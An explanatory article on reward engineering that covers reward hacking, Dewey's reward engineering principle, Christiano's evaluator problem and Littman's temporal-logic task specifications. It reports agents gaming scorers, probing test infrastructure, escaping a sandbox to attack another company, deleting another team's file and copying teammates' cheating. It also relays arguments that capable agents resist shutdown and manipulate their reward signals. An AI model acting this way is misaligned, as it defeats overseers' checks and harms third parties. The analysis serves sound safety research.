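# Reward engineering: specifying an AI agent's objective in parts

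## What is a reward function, and why is it hard to write one?

Reward engineering is the design of the score that an artificial agent learns to maximise. It is part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. After each step, the program receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program to increase its total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, robots, video recommendation and power grids, and companies now use it to train the language models behind AI assistants.

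A reward function is a rule for scoring an agent's behaviour, not a set of instructions for the agent to follow. Training finds behaviour that scores well under the rule, but this is often not the behaviour that the person who wrote the rule had in mind.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function. For a household robot, a state might record where the robot is, what it is carrying and how much charge its battery has. An action might be rolling forward or closing the gripper. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

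Training aims at the total reward over time, which goes by the name of the return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the return of a run with rewards r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on as

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … = Σ γ^t r_t

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later counts for 0.8³ × 10 = 5.12. Discounting favours earlier rewards, and a γ below 1 keeps the total finite in tasks that never end. Because outcomes usually depend partly on chance, the value of a policy is its average return. A policy is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy has a higher value under that function, even if the function is badly chosen.

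Suppose a robot has to carry a cup to a table, and it receives a reward of 10 on the step when it arrives and 0 on every other step. The short route takes two steps, but the robot knocks over a vase on the first. The long route goes around the vase and takes four steps. With a discount factor of 0.8, the return is 0.8 × 10 = 8 on the short route and 0.8³ × 10 = 5.12 on the long route, so the optimal policy takes the short route and breaks the vase.

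The vase comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who use it to show how a robot that earns reward only for moving a box will treat whatever stands in its path. The obvious repair is a penalty for breaking the vase, and it works if the number is right:

| Penalty for the vase | γ | Return, short route | Return, long route | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
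| 0 | 0.8 | 8 | 5.12 | short |
| 2 | 0.8 | 6 | 5.12 | short |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 5.12 | long |
| 3 | 0.7 | 4 | 3.43 | short |

At γ = 0.8, the switch comes at a penalty of 2.88. That figure depends on the length of the detour, the discount factor and the reward for delivery, not on what the vase is worth to its owner. The choice of γ doesn't always reflect a considered view of how much delay matters, either. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) observe in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* that laboratories may tune how far ahead the agent plans until the behaviour looks right.

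### The wish, the score and the behaviour

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the example, it always included leaving the vase unbroken. The written reward function is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. The agent's behaviour comes from whatever policy training produces, which may not be optimal even for the proxy.

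An agent can behave badly because its reward function doesn't capture what the designer wants, or because the agent fails to learn what the function rewards. Amodei and colleagues distinguish these two problems. A wrong objective function leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". With a correct one, harm can still result from too little data or from a model too weak to learn the task. Reward engineering mainly concerns the wrong objective, which better learning does not fix and may well make worse.

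Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that does badly on the true objective. As a formal counterpart, Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions "hackable" if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but harmless, because no change of policy that raises the proxy score lowers the true one. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that had been cleaning the bedroom and kitchen can switch to cleaning only the attic, which raises its score from 0 to 1 while the value to the owner falls from 2 to 1.

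Wrong weights are also safe in some cases and hackable in others. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, while the owner would prefer the kitchen. A designer who doesn't know the exact weights can't easily tell whether a proxy is safe.

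If the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only when one of them is constant, meaning that it rates every policy alike. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding standard, since a pair fails it if even one possible change of policy would raise one reward and lower the other. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same point: knowing that a pair is hackable does not settle whether the policy that training produces will be good, bad or disastrous. Finding that out requires experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite one set in which researchers built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and trained agents on them, and reward hacking appeared in five.

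### Where the difficulty comes from

Designers leave most of what they want unstated. Someone who asks for a box to be moved across the room also wants the vase whole, the walls undamaged and the electrical sockets dry. A person would infer these conditions, but a reward function that omits them gives them no weight. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent may then cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. Designers commonly add a penalty for each harm they think of, but the list has no natural end. Sometimes the reward function fails to capture the task itself. Lambert and colleagues describe an agent in a maze whose reward is so badly specified that it avoids the maze altogether to keep the time down.

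Commercial systems have the same problem. A video service can measure how long people watch and train a system to maximise it. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, point out that users of a social network presumably do not come to spend as much time there as possible. They want something of value from it, which the network cannot measure directly.

Reward functions are also hard to write because the reward is a single number. This reflects a working assumption of the field, the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which holds that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The hypothesis has served the field well, but it requires the designer to compare things that have no common measure, such as seconds of delay and the loss of a vase. In *Three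 Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask in what "currency" anyone would measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. A person can decline to rank happiness against justice, or rank them differently from case to case, but a reward function has to rank them. The hypothesis also holds only for goals that meet certain mathematical conditions.

A reward function is also hard to write because training tries many behaviours that the designer can't imagine and so can't check. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) treats a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one in the situations an existing policy visits. Optimisation pushes the agent towards new situations, where the correlation can break down, and the agent may finish with less true reward than the policy it started from. Skalse and colleagues describe this pattern in earlier experiments, where the proxy and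 true reward rise together for a while before the true reward collapses and the proxy keeps rising. Daniel Dewey, whose work gave reward engineering its name, expected the problem to grow as agents become more general.

### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) gives the standard example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players understand that the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

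The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains the failure in terms of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. The targets were meant as such steps, but they reappeared, so the agent could collect rewards indefinitely without making progress. The learning algorithm worked as designed, but the best policy under the score was no longer to race.

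Language models can behave similarly. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid worlds into text, including a boat race in which the agent should follow arrows round a circuit. They kept a hidden score for laps alongside the reward the agent could observe. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, settled into stepping on and off one arrow tile, even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a Chinese model, completed laps. But GPT-5-mini also earned less of the observed reward (about 9, against 24 for Qwen). Because it did badly on both measures, this is a weaker case of reward hacking than the original boat.

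When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap between observed and hidden scores widened. The models started out capable enough to find a locally rewarding habit, and they settled into it before finding anything better.

The rate of such behaviour varies widely among the newest systems. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The low rates show that developers can make cheating rare, at least on tests like these. We can't tell from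 them how much of this is due to better reward functions, because the tests measure finished models and not the rewards that trained them.

### Writing the reward in parts

Return to the household robot. Its owner wants the chores done, reasonably fast, with nothing broken and without a large electricity bill. A designer could write a separate score for each:

reward at each step = 10 × (task done) − 0.2 × (time) − 3 × (breakages) − 0.1 × (energy)

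Each of the four terms is a component, a separately stated part of a reward. A reward that combines components by an explicit rule is a structured reward. The rule here is a weighted sum, but it could instead set a limit on breakages that greater speed cannot offset, or move from one goal to the next as the job proceeds. Every component is itself a proxy, so the breakage term measures whatever the robot's sensors register as a breakage.

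Writing a reward as separate terms is attractive because someone can read the four terms, notice that none of them mentions noise or the cat, and add one that does. But the terms interact. In the cup example, a breakage penalty of 3 was just enough to send the robot round the vase, since the long route scored 5.12 and the short one 5. Adding a time penalty of 0.2 per step, and leaving energy aside, lowers the long route to 4.53 and the short one to 4.64. The time penalty is reasonable and the breakage term hasn't changed, but the robot now breaks the vase again.

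Additive rewards like this are already common, and designers mostly set the numbers by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving cars trained by reinforcement learning. For eight of them, the designers described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had followed much the same process: they wrote a weighted sum, trained the agent, looked at how it drove, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Only one of the ten publications fully set out its reward function along with the discount factor and the other settings that give it meaning. Even experienced people seem to find rewards hard to write. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked 11 practitioners to test an aid for choosing between reward functions. It used a toy world about hunger and thirst because earlier research had found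 that practitioners struggle to write a good reward even there.

So dividing a reward into parts is not enough. Proposals for structured rewards go further than a tuned sum by using explicit limits, stages and rules of priority. They are useful only if writing the parts separately makes the whole reward easier to get right.

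## What did Dewey argue about rewards and more general agents?

Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2014 that as reinforcement learning agents become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that elicit the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. He called this the reward engineering principle. His paper, *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, appeared in *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, a collection of AAAI symposium papers.

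An agent is more general if it can handle a wider range of tasks and settings, and more autonomous if it acts for longer without a person checking its work. A chess program is narrow, so a reward for winning covers nearly everything anyone wants from it, and a bad reward leads to a few lost games. An agent that manages a company's computers has to respect many wishes that nobody has written down, and it can do real damage before anyone notices.

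The principle makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. A flawed reward could do more damage in a more powerful agent even if rewards were no harder to write, and rewards could become harder to write even for agents that never get the chance to do much harm. Dewey's paper also includes notation and preliminary formal results. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later adopted the paper's term and the problem it describes, but not its formalism. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives arguments that bear on both claims as part of a wider research agenda.

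### Why rewards matter more

Russell and colleagues distinguish verification, which is about whether a system meets its formal requirements, from validity, which is about whether a system that meets them still behaves in unwanted ways. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This fully meets the requirement, but the requirement is wrong because it should have concerned the cleanliness of the floor, not the amount of dirt collected. No proof can rule out such a fault, because the proof would need a formal statement of what is desirable, and the faulty requirement was the designer's attempt at one.

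This vacuum cleaner wastes electricity and leaves the floor dirty. The same sort of error does more harm in an agent with more power and less supervision, which is the main argument for the "more important" half of the principle. The error may also be harder to correct. Russell and colleagues point out that an agent choosing the best actions for its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including a person who wants to switch it off or give it a different task. The designers of self-driving cars who tuned their rewards by trial and error could rely on failures to do little harm and on the agent not to resist changes to its rewards, but neither is safe to assume with a powerful agent.

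An incident in July 2026 suggests how the harm can grow. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The scorer was part of a test, not training, so this wasn't strictly a reward function failure. But like the vacuum cleaner, the agents pursued a score instead of what it was meant to measure, and they harmed another company in the process.

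Generality adds another risk, because a general agent carries habits from one task to another. A narrow agent such as the boat-racing program has only one task, so what it learns can't affect others. Faisal also describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct elsewhere. If that holds widely, a loophole in one training exercise is a problem for everything the agent does afterwards.

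### Why rewards get harder to write

The "more difficult" half needs its own argument, and there are at least three, which don't all depend on the same thing.

Russell and colleagues doubt that anyone can explicitly write down human preferences for an agent that acts across many domains. Their example is a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, that covers an entire body of law. Even a literal version was far out of reach when they wrote, and they thought it would work badly because lawmakers expect people with ordinary human values to interpret the law case by case. Language models have weakened this argument somewhat, because a designer can now write a rule in plain English and have a model judge whether the agent followed it. But the reward is then only as good as the model's judgement, and the agent trains against that judgement.

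Rewards can also fail in new situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers think of particular training scenarios and make sure that the reward produces the right behaviour in those. The same reward may lead the agent astray when it meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain. A more general agent meets more new situations, so the scenarios the designer checked make up a smaller share of what it will face.

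The argument most specific to capable agents concerns the reward signal itself. Russell and colleagues expect something like Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. They write that sophisticated agents are likely to try to manipulate their reward signals or control them directly. Suppose a program rewards an agent for passing a set of tests and stores the result in a file. An agent that doesn't know what a file is has to pass the tests, but a more capable agent can edit the file instead. The same reward goes from adequate to useless because the agent improved, so past success with a reward is poor evidence that it will work on the next agent.

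Greater capability could also make the designer's job easier. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that methods too demanding for current systems may become practical as systems improve, and they suggest agents that learn human values while they operate. Whether rewards become harder to design overall therefore depends on whether methods of checking an agent improve as fast as the agent's ability to get around them, which the three arguments above don't settle.

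### Whose idea was it to divide the reward?

Dewey's principle explains why the problem grows, but it doesn't imply that designers should build rewards from separate parts. The case for doing so comes mostly from other people. Russell and colleagues discuss modular designs, in which guarantees about individual components combine into a guarantee about the whole system. But they mean modules of the agent, such as its model of the world, and they discuss them as an aid to verification. For stating human preferences, they favour learning.

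*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction in its citations. It cites Dewey, among others, for the reward-design problem, and work by Michael Littman, one of its co-authors, for the view of rewards as a kind of programming language. Littman's proposal for a layer between task and reward is the best-known structured answer to the reward-design problem.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how hard it can be to choose the numbers in a reward, even in a very small world. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal square without stepping in lava, and the run ends when it reaches either. The obvious reward gives lava the lowest number, ordinary squares a middle one and the goal the highest. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards that respected this order. In 90.5 per cent of cases, another policy did better than the reward's best policy at either reaching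 the goal early or staying out of the lava, and at least as well at the other.

One of their examples gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for each step on an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. At a discount factor of 0.9, wandering for ever costs 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 points, while lava costs only 1. So the reward makes lava a cheap way out, even though it ranks lava below everything else. Zhou and colleagues' remedy is a rule of combination:

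reward for lava < (reward for an ordinary square) / (1 − γ) < reward for the goal

The middle term is the total for staying on ordinary squares forever. Any three numbers that satisfy the rule lead to a policy that no other policy beats in the sense above. The designer doesn't need to know how likely the agent is to slip from one square to another.

This structure helps, but the designer still has to sort every state into lava, goal or ordinary ground. That's easy on a grid. For a household robot, it means listing everything that could go wrong in a house, and the rule for combining the parts doesn't shorten that list. Dewey's principle predicts that this work grows as the robot becomes more general.

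### Christiano's reward engineering problem

Researchers have used "reward engineering" to mean several things. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) applies the term to a broad set of techniques that includes writing reward functions from scratch and using other algorithms to design them. Christiano used it in two narrower senses and credited the term to Dewey both times.

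Paul Christiano's post *Reward engineering* uses the term to mean replacing an objective that is hard to optimise with a more convenient proxy that is itself a machine learning system. One of his examples is the generative adversarial network, in which a program learns to produce realistic samples by trying to fool a second program that learns to spot fakes. The second program supplies the score, so nobody has to write a formula for "realistic". Christiano thought the approach would matter for controlling AI, because information about what people want often comes only from slow and expensive human judgement. He suggested training a model to predict those judgements and using its predictions as the reward. Dewey wrote about the designer's difficulty, while Christiano uses the term for a family of techniques for getting around it.

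Christiano then posed what he called the reward engineering problem. An agent A acts and produces a transcript of what it did. Some process gives the transcript a reward between 0 and 1, and training pushes A to increase that reward. An evaluator H, which is smarter than A and makes good decisions, can help with the scoring. The designer may consult H as often as necessary, whatever resources that takes. The problem is to design the scoring so that A's best strategy is also to make good decisions.

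The assumption about H is generous because it removes the worry that no one competent is available to judge the agent. Even with it, Christiano found serious difficulties in each of the three approaches he considered.

Under direct supervision, H looks at what A did and rates it. Suppose A's task is to draw an original picture, and A copies an existing one with some changes. A needed only one picture to copy from, but H would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure it was original. H may be smarter overall and yet know less than A about this particular action. Christiano suggests transparency, such as showing H which picture A was looking at. That works less well if A memorised the picture during training. The designer could also train A to explain itself, but an honest explanation will sometimes lower A's score, so the two aims conflict.

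In imitation learning, H demonstrates the task and A learns to behave similarly, but A may lack H's skill. Christiano imagines H stacking blocks quickly and building a tower that stays up 99 per cent of the time. If A works at that speed, its tower always falls. A ought to stack slowly, but H never does, so a good imitation of H includes the speed and the occasional collapse. H could deliberately work in a way that A can manage, but finding that way may be harder than building the tower. Imitation learning also needs a way to judge how close the imitation is, and a program trained to tell A's pictures from H's will have as much trouble spotting a copied picture as H did.

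Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain H's behaviour, then trains A on that function. But if H always builds a perfect tower quickly, its behaviour doesn't show whether a tall, shaky tower is better than a short, stable one, or how much delay a sturdier tower is worth. A designer who writes the reward as a weighted sum has to choose weights for these trade-offs, and learning the reward from an expert doesn't necessarily supply them. The inferred function also has to judge A's actions, which brings back the difficulties of direct supervision. Christiano considered this the more serious problem.

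He was still optimistic about progress, but he thought that without a practical solution, developers were unlikely to be able to train reinforcement learning agents that were robustly beneficial. His analysis supports the "more difficult" half of Dewey's principle by attributing the difficulty to a gap between what the agent knows and what the evaluator knows, which even a smarter evaluator may not close.

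### Do more capable agents cheat more?

Gray Swan's December 2026 results for 20 models don't fit a simple reading of Dewey's principle, which would predict that the most capable agents cheat the most. As Faisal explains, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
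|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Greater capability doesn't by itself lead to more cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available, and it cheated least. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than the older Opus 5. The estimates are rough (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

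This counts against the simple reading, but Dewey's claim was about how hard it is to design a good reward, not how often finished agents misbehave. A developer that works much harder on its rewards could reduce cheating even as designing them gets more difficult, just as aircraft became safer as they became more complicated. The differences between developers fit this explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic hold the seven lowest places. Other explanations also fit, such as better monitoring during training, or a test that happens to resemble what those two companies train on.

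Earlier results from 2026 suggest that greater capability alone doesn't explain the low rates. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran its cybersecurity tests 475 times for each model, and three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent of runs. The evaluation group METR detected more cheating by the last of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, than by any public model it had tested before, Forkast reports. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1 per cent came a few months later on a different test, so comparing the figures can't show the size of the improvement.

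Some ways of reducing cheating take little effort. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Telling the models firmly not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. These were instructions, not rewards, but penalising one bad behaviour can also lead to a different one.

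A low rate of cheating in one setting may not carry over to another, either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models, using more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat, 94 per cent cheated too when the cheat had been accepted, and 34 per cent did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A developer that wants honest agents in teams therefore has one more situation to design for, and Dewey's principle predicts this kind of growth in the designer's task.

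So the 2026 figures fit the "more difficult" claim but don't confirm it. The claim becomes impossible to refute if every high cheating rate is taken as evidence of difficulty and every low one as evidence of effort. A fair test would compare successive models from the same developer, recording how often each cheats and how much work went into its rewards. If cheating kept falling while the work per model did not increase, Dewey would have been wrong about difficulty, though he could still be right that mistakes do more harm.

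## Why did Littman want a layer between the task and the reward?

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, had spent some years looking for easier ways to tell agents what to do. He co-wrote *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014), which described a system that learned the meaning of words in English commands from demonstrations. That system still used a reward function to define each task. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) later argued in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that reward functions are the wrong place to define tasks.

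Littman and his colleagues argue that rewards are excellent for controlling an agent's behaviour but poor for specifying it when the same specification has to work in different environments. They conclude that designers need an intermediate language, in which they state the task once, and a mechanical procedure that turns the statement into a reward for whichever environment the agent is in.

Few researchers would dispute the first step, because reinforcement learning has many good methods for maximising a reward. The second step needs an argument. The third follows only if the new language avoids the fault that Littman and colleagues find in rewards.

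### Rewards as programs

Littman and colleagues compare specifying behaviour to programming. The reward function is the program, the MDP (the agent's environment) is the input, and reinforcement learning runs the program on the input to produce the output, a policy. Someone who writes a sorting program expects it to sort any list, and a designer who writes a reward for a household robot would likewise want the reward to work in any house.

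Designers often have to change the reward values when the environment changes. They then try several rewards, training the agent on each one where it will work, which defeats much of the purpose of having it learn on its own. The designers of self-driving cars who tuned weighted sums by trial and error did much the same.

Delays and breakages have no common unit, so designers have to decide how to weigh one against the other. In the example that Littman and colleagues give, sometimes no weighting is right.

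### A penalty that stops working

An agent chooses between two actions, a1 and a2. If it takes a1, it spends one step in a bad state, such as bumping into a table, and then reaches the goal. If it takes a2, it usually reaches the goal without touching anything, but with probability p it slips into another bad state and stays there forever.

The designer wants the agent to maximize its chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. That chance is zero with a1 and 1 − p with a2, so a2 is better whenever p is below 1.

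Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor γ. The average returns are:

return of a1 = −r + γ

return of a2 = (1 − p)γ − p × r / (1 − γ)

The fraction in the second line is the total penalty for being stuck forever, r + γr + γ²r and so on. The agent prefers a2 if the second return is larger than the first, which simplifies to:

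r(1 − p / (1 − γ)) > pγ

With γ = 0.8, the penalties that produce the right choice are as follows.

| Slip probability p | Condition for preferring a2 | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75r > 0.04 | r above 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.5r > 0.08 | r above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | 0.25r > 0.12 | r above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | 0.05r > 0.152 | r above 3.04 |
| 0.2 | 0 > 0.16 | none |
| 0.3 | −0.5r > 0.24 | only r below −0.48 |

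A penalty of 0.2 is enough when the agent slips one time in ten, but not when it slips slightly more often. Once the slip probability reaches 0.2, no positive penalty works. A negative penalty does work above that point, but Littman and colleagues dismiss it because it would reward the agent for bumping into things.

The reward fails because it adds up visits to bad states, while the designer cares only about whether there are any. With a1, the agent makes exactly one visit. With a2, the expected discounted number of visits is p / (1 − γ), which is 1.5 when p is 0.3. Raising r makes both totals worse in the same proportion, so a2 still looks worse than a1, even though the probability of at least one visit is 1 with a1 and only 0.3 with a2. Making the agent more far-sighted makes the problem worse, because the penalty no longer favours a2 once the slip probability p reaches 1 − γ, which is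 just 1 per cent when γ is 0.99.

Littman and colleagues' conclusion that no reward function can produce the right behaviour here is too strong, because their calculation gives every bad state the same penalty. A designer who knew the layout could penalise the table but not the trap, and the agent would then choose a2. But that reward would be useless or harmful in a building with a different layout, so the example still supports their point about environments. Ending the run at the first bad state would also work, since the agent could never make a second visit. This changes the rules of the environment instead of the reward, and it resembles the solution they propose.

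### Stating the task in temporal logic

Their proposal starts from linear temporal logic, or LTL, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Computer scientists first used it to specify what a system should do so they could verify that it did. A formula combines simple facts, such as "collision" or "at goal", using "and", "or", "not" and a few operators that refer to time. A labelling function detects which facts hold in each state.

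The main operators are X (at the next step), G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). If b stands for "in a bad state" and g for "at the goal", the task in the example is

¬b U g

or "avoid b until g". A run satisfies this formula if the agent reaches g at some point and b does not hold at any step before then. An agent that avoids every bad state but never reaches the goal fails.

Each run either satisfies the formula or violates it, and the agent tries to maximize the probability of satisfying it. The agent therefore prefers a2 whether p is 0.1 or 0.3, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty. For the household robot, the formula is "don't break the vase until the cup is on the table". The short route always violates it and the long route satisfies it, so the designer doesn't need to know that the penalty for breaking the vase must exceed 2.88.

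Littman and colleagues show that several standard test problems in reinforcement learning are easy to write in this form:

| Problem | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a steep hill | F top | Reach the top eventually |
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | G ¬dropped | Never drop the pole |
| Carry a taxi passenger | F (collected ∧ F delivered) | Collect the passenger, then deliver them |
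| Swing a pendulum upright | F G upright | Get it upright eventually and keep it there |

The first two could also be written as simple rewards. The taxi formula specifies an order of events, and the pendulum formula separates reaching a position from holding it. A designer can express both without deciding how many points each stage is worth.

### Why agents can't reliably learn the classical version

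Temporal logic has a serious drawback for an agent that must learn by trial and error. Many of its formulas concern an infinite future, over which a tiny difference between two actions can become decisive.

Suppose an agent is in a good state and its task, "always g", is to stay there forever. One of its two actions always keeps it there, while the other has a one-in-a-million chance of making it leave on each step. Repeating the first action forever satisfies the task with probability 1, but repeating the second satisfies it with probability 0, because the agent will eventually leave. An agent that tries the second action 10,000 times has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it fail, and until it sees a failure, it can't tell the two actions apart. With discounted rewards, by contrast, a small enough error in the agent's model of its environment causes only a small loss of reward.

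*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) identifies exactly which formulas have this problem. It uses a standard test of learnability called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). An algorithm passes if it finds a policy as close to the best one as the designer likes, with a probability as high as the designer likes. The number of trials it needs may depend on those two choices and on the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, since the agent isn't given them.

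Their argument uses a pair of environments that look the same until something rare happens. In both, the agent waits in a starting state and has to reach a state h. In the first environment, action a1 leads to h with probability p on each try, and a2 leads with the same probability to a dead end. In the second, the actions swap roles. Until the agent leaves the starting state, it can only guess which environment it is in, and it will be wrong in at least one of the two half the time. To keep the chance of failure below δ, it needs at least

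N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. For δ = 0.1, this comes to 16 trials when p is 0.1, 161 when p is 0.01 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Because the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number of trials is enough.

Yang and colleagues proved that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is "finitary", meaning that after some fixed number of steps every run has either satisfied or violated it, whatever happens next. "Hold a for 100 steps" is finitary. "Eventually reach the goal" is not, because an agent that hasn't arrived yet might still do so, and "never collide" is not, because a collision might still happen. "Avoid b until g" isn't finitary either, since an agent can go any length of time without reaching b or g. To extend the argument to every non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues looked for behaviour that would satisfy (or violate) the formula if repeated forever,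 but whose result a later event could always reverse. They then built a pair of environments around that event.

They also tested 15 combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001 in the two-environment example, the algorithms needed more and more trials to find a good policy reliably. The experiments add little to the proof, but they show that the difficulty affects algorithms people use. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that no PAC algorithm can handle all safety tasks, in which the agent must always stay within a safe set of states. Yang and colleagues' result is stronger because it applies to each formula separately.

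Designers can get round the theorem if they know something about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives a PAC algorithm for all LTL formulas, but the algorithm needs to know roughly how long a run must be to show the agent's long-term behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs no such knowledge, but sets no advance limit on how long learning will take. The algorithm guesses that the smallest transition probability in the environment is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and learns afresh with each guess. With probability 1, it reaches a stage after which every policy it produces is optimal for reaching a target. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so the designer can't tell when the algorithm has reached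 it.

### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues noticed the "stay forever" problem in 2017 and changed the logic to solve it. In geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring on every step. "Always g" becomes "g holds until the operator expires", and "eventually g" becomes "g happens before the operator expires". The name comes from the geometric distribution, which describes the wait for an event that has the same chance of happening on each step.

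Let μ be the probability that an operator expires on a given step, so that it expires after 1/μ steps on average, or 10 steps when μ is 0.1. Littman and colleagues use μ this way when they construct their reward, but when they introduce GLTL they use it for the probability of continuing, so some of their formulas need converting.

If an agent has a chance q of leaving the good state on each step, its probability of satisfying "always g" is now about

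μ / (μ + q)

This changes gradually as q changes, whereas the classical probability drops straight from 1 to 0:

| Chance q of leaving on each step | Classical "always g" | GLTL "always g", μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.91 |

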